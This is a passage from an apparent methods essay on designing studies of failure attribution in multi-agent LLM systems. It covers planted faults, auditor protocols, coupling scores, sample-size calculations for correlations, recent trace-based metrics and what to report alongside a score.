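The faults should also vary in difficulty. A faulty tool that returns an error message is easy to find however the subsystems are connected. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign, and the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. But if the faults are too hard to find, every system will look equally bad. The best model that Zhang and colleagues tested identified both the type and the location of a fault only 22% of the time.

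Planted faults avoid the disagreements between experts that *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* documents, but they tend to have a single cause, so the study should also include some natural failures. *DoVer* (2025) tests a proposed explanation for such a failure by changing the suspected step and running the system three times, then classifies the explanation as validated, partially validated, refuted or inconclusive. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds that the rerun must preserve everything that happened before the change, because if the whole task starts again, it may succeed by chance while the original problem remains.

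### Running the audits

Auditors, whether people or AI models, would receive the same fields for every event, neutral names for the components and the same time limit. The researchers would record how often each auditor named the right component and step, how long it took to reach a correct verdict, and what share of the company's rules could not be decided from the record. These rules should concern where information went, such as a ban on using one customer's details in another customer's reply, because rules about single actions could be decided equally well in every version.

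The researchers should calculate the coupling scores from the designs and from separate fault-free runs, and publish them before the audits begin. They should also name one main comparison in advance, because testing five scores against three outcomes makes 15 comparisons. If none of the relationships were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level would be 54%.

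To test whether the results transfer, the researchers would fit a forecast on five frameworks, apply it to the sixth, and repeat this until each framework had been left out once. They would do this with the simple predictors alone, then with coupling added. A useful coupling score should reduce the forecast errors by more than the usual variation between frameworks. Kim and colleagues' coordination measures raised the variation explained by only 0.3 percentage points, while their full model's results varied across test groups with a standard deviation of 17 points.

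### Counting systems, not traces

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 traces from each of four topologies. They will know each topology's attribution accuracy to within about three percentage points. But for a claim about topology, they will have only four data points, each pairing a coupling score with an accuracy. If the hub design also has clearer prompts, all its traces will share that advantage, and collecting more of them will not average it out.

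To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 with four data points and 0.997 with three. Zhou and colleagues ran more than 29,000 executions, but on three topologies, which gives only three data points for testing a coupling score. Their results are strong evidence that the flat arrangement tolerated these faults better than the other two, but provide no evidence that a coupling score explains why. Most of the advantage came when the message handing evidence to a later agent was lost. The flat arrangement's success rate was then about 66.5 percentage points higher, while faults at the two earlier stages made a difference of less than 0.7 points.

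The right unit to count depends on the claim. A study of whether fuller logs help auditors of one particular system can count traces. If the claim is that a score works across frameworks in general, the unit is the framework, so a hundred systems from six frameworks provide only six independent tests. When Kim and colleagues recalculated their uncertainty to allow for similarities between configurations tested on the same benchmark, it grew by a factor of up to 2.9 for some predictors.

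### How many systems a study needs

The required number depends on the correlation, *r*, that the researchers want to be able to detect:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. A reasonable starting point is 0.34, the correlation between ValueFlow's forecast of influence and the measured effect. That value gives a *z* of 0.354 and an *n* of 65.6, so the study needs about 66 independent systems.

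| Correlation to detect | Variation explained | Systems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 30 |
| 0.34 | 12% | 66 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 194 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 783 |

In practice, 66 systems is a minimum. Average accuracy may differ between frameworks, and comparing each system only with others in its own framework raises the number to 71 for six frameworks. Measurement noise raises it further. Suppose true accuracy averages 30% and varies between systems with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Fifty runs per system would measure each system's accuracy with a standard error of 6.5 points, which would shrink a true correlation of 0.34 to about 0.29. The study would then need about 100 systems and 5,000 audits. At 14 minutes each, roughly what experts needed for short traces, the audits would take nearly 1,200 hours, so AI auditors would probably have to do most of them, with people auditing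 a sample.

Incremental validity can be even harder to establish. Suppose audit difficulty has a correlation of 0.34 with coupling and 0.40 with system size, and size has a correlation of 0.50 with coupling. After allowing for size, coupling's correlation with difficulty falls to 0.18, and detecting it takes about 250 systems, even without noise or differences between frameworks. If the researchers instead chose systems so that size and coupling were unrelated, the correlation after allowing for size would be 0.37, and 56 systems would be enough. This is a strong reason to build systems for the study instead of collecting existing ones, where larger systems tend to be more coupled.

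### Recent proposals for metrics

Several recent papers propose metrics that such a study could include, but few of these metrics have been tested much. Souza and Machado (2026), in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, link each component of an agent to the behaviour it produces and then to a metric for that behaviour. For a planner, the metric might be how consistent its plans are. They intend to test whether metrics chosen this way are better than general success rates for identifying the faulty component, which is close to the outcome an auditor cares about. So far they have published the plan but no results.

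*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) defines metrics that a program can calculate from a detailed trace. These include the first step that breaks a rule, the share of planted faults that the system detects and contains, and two rates for unsupported claims. If a reply about the kettle makes five claims, two of them have no evidence in the trace, and a later step relies on one of those two, the unsupported claim rate is 0.40 and the propagation rate is 0.20. The propagation rate is a plausible coupling measure because it counts only the unsupported claims that later steps rely on. This framework is also untested, and its empirical study is still under way.

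Barrak's metrics have had more testing. The repair rate measures how often a stage corrects a wrong answer, and the harm rate measures how often it makes a right answer wrong. A third metric identifies the stage where an uncorrected error began. Barrak calculated all three for eight combinations of three language models on 673 questions. All eight combinations had the same order of roles, so the results can't show how wiring affects the metrics. The method also requires a correct answer for every stage. This is easy to provide when all three stages answer the same multiple-choice question, but version A's retriever returns documents, and someone would have to decide which documents were correct.

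*AgentTrace* (2026) builds a graph from execution logs and uses each action's position and connections to search for the cause of a failure, without calling a language model. Its test scenarios are synthetic. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) derives warning signs from traces and applies them to one question-answering system with three agents, which counts as one data point by the standard of the previous calculation.

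### What to report with a score

A coupling score means little without a description of how someone obtained it. The example below is for version B, with invented data.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | Planner, retriever, writer, checker and sender; the notepad counts as a channel |
| Link | One component's text enters another's context, directly or through the notepad |
| Runs | 300 consecutive letters, none excluded |
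| Score | Propagation cost of 0.84; no component read the sender's notes |
| Uncertainty | A single link from the sender to the planner would raise the score to 1.00 |
| Channels not observed | The customer database; the language model that the writer and checker share |

The number of runs matters because rare links are easy to miss. A link that appears on one letter in a hundred has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 letters, and a 5% chance of never appearing in 300. Resampling the recorded runs, the usual way to calculate uncertainty, does not solve this problem, because no resample can contain a link that appeared in none of them. The analyst has to compare the traces with the design and list the channels that were open but unused.

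Audit results need a margin of error too. Paduraru and colleagues recommend using standard confidence intervals for proportions and reporting each task category separately. If auditors find the right step in 15 of 50 runs, their accuracy is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 44%. Two systems on which auditors score 30% and 40% may therefore be equally easy to audit.
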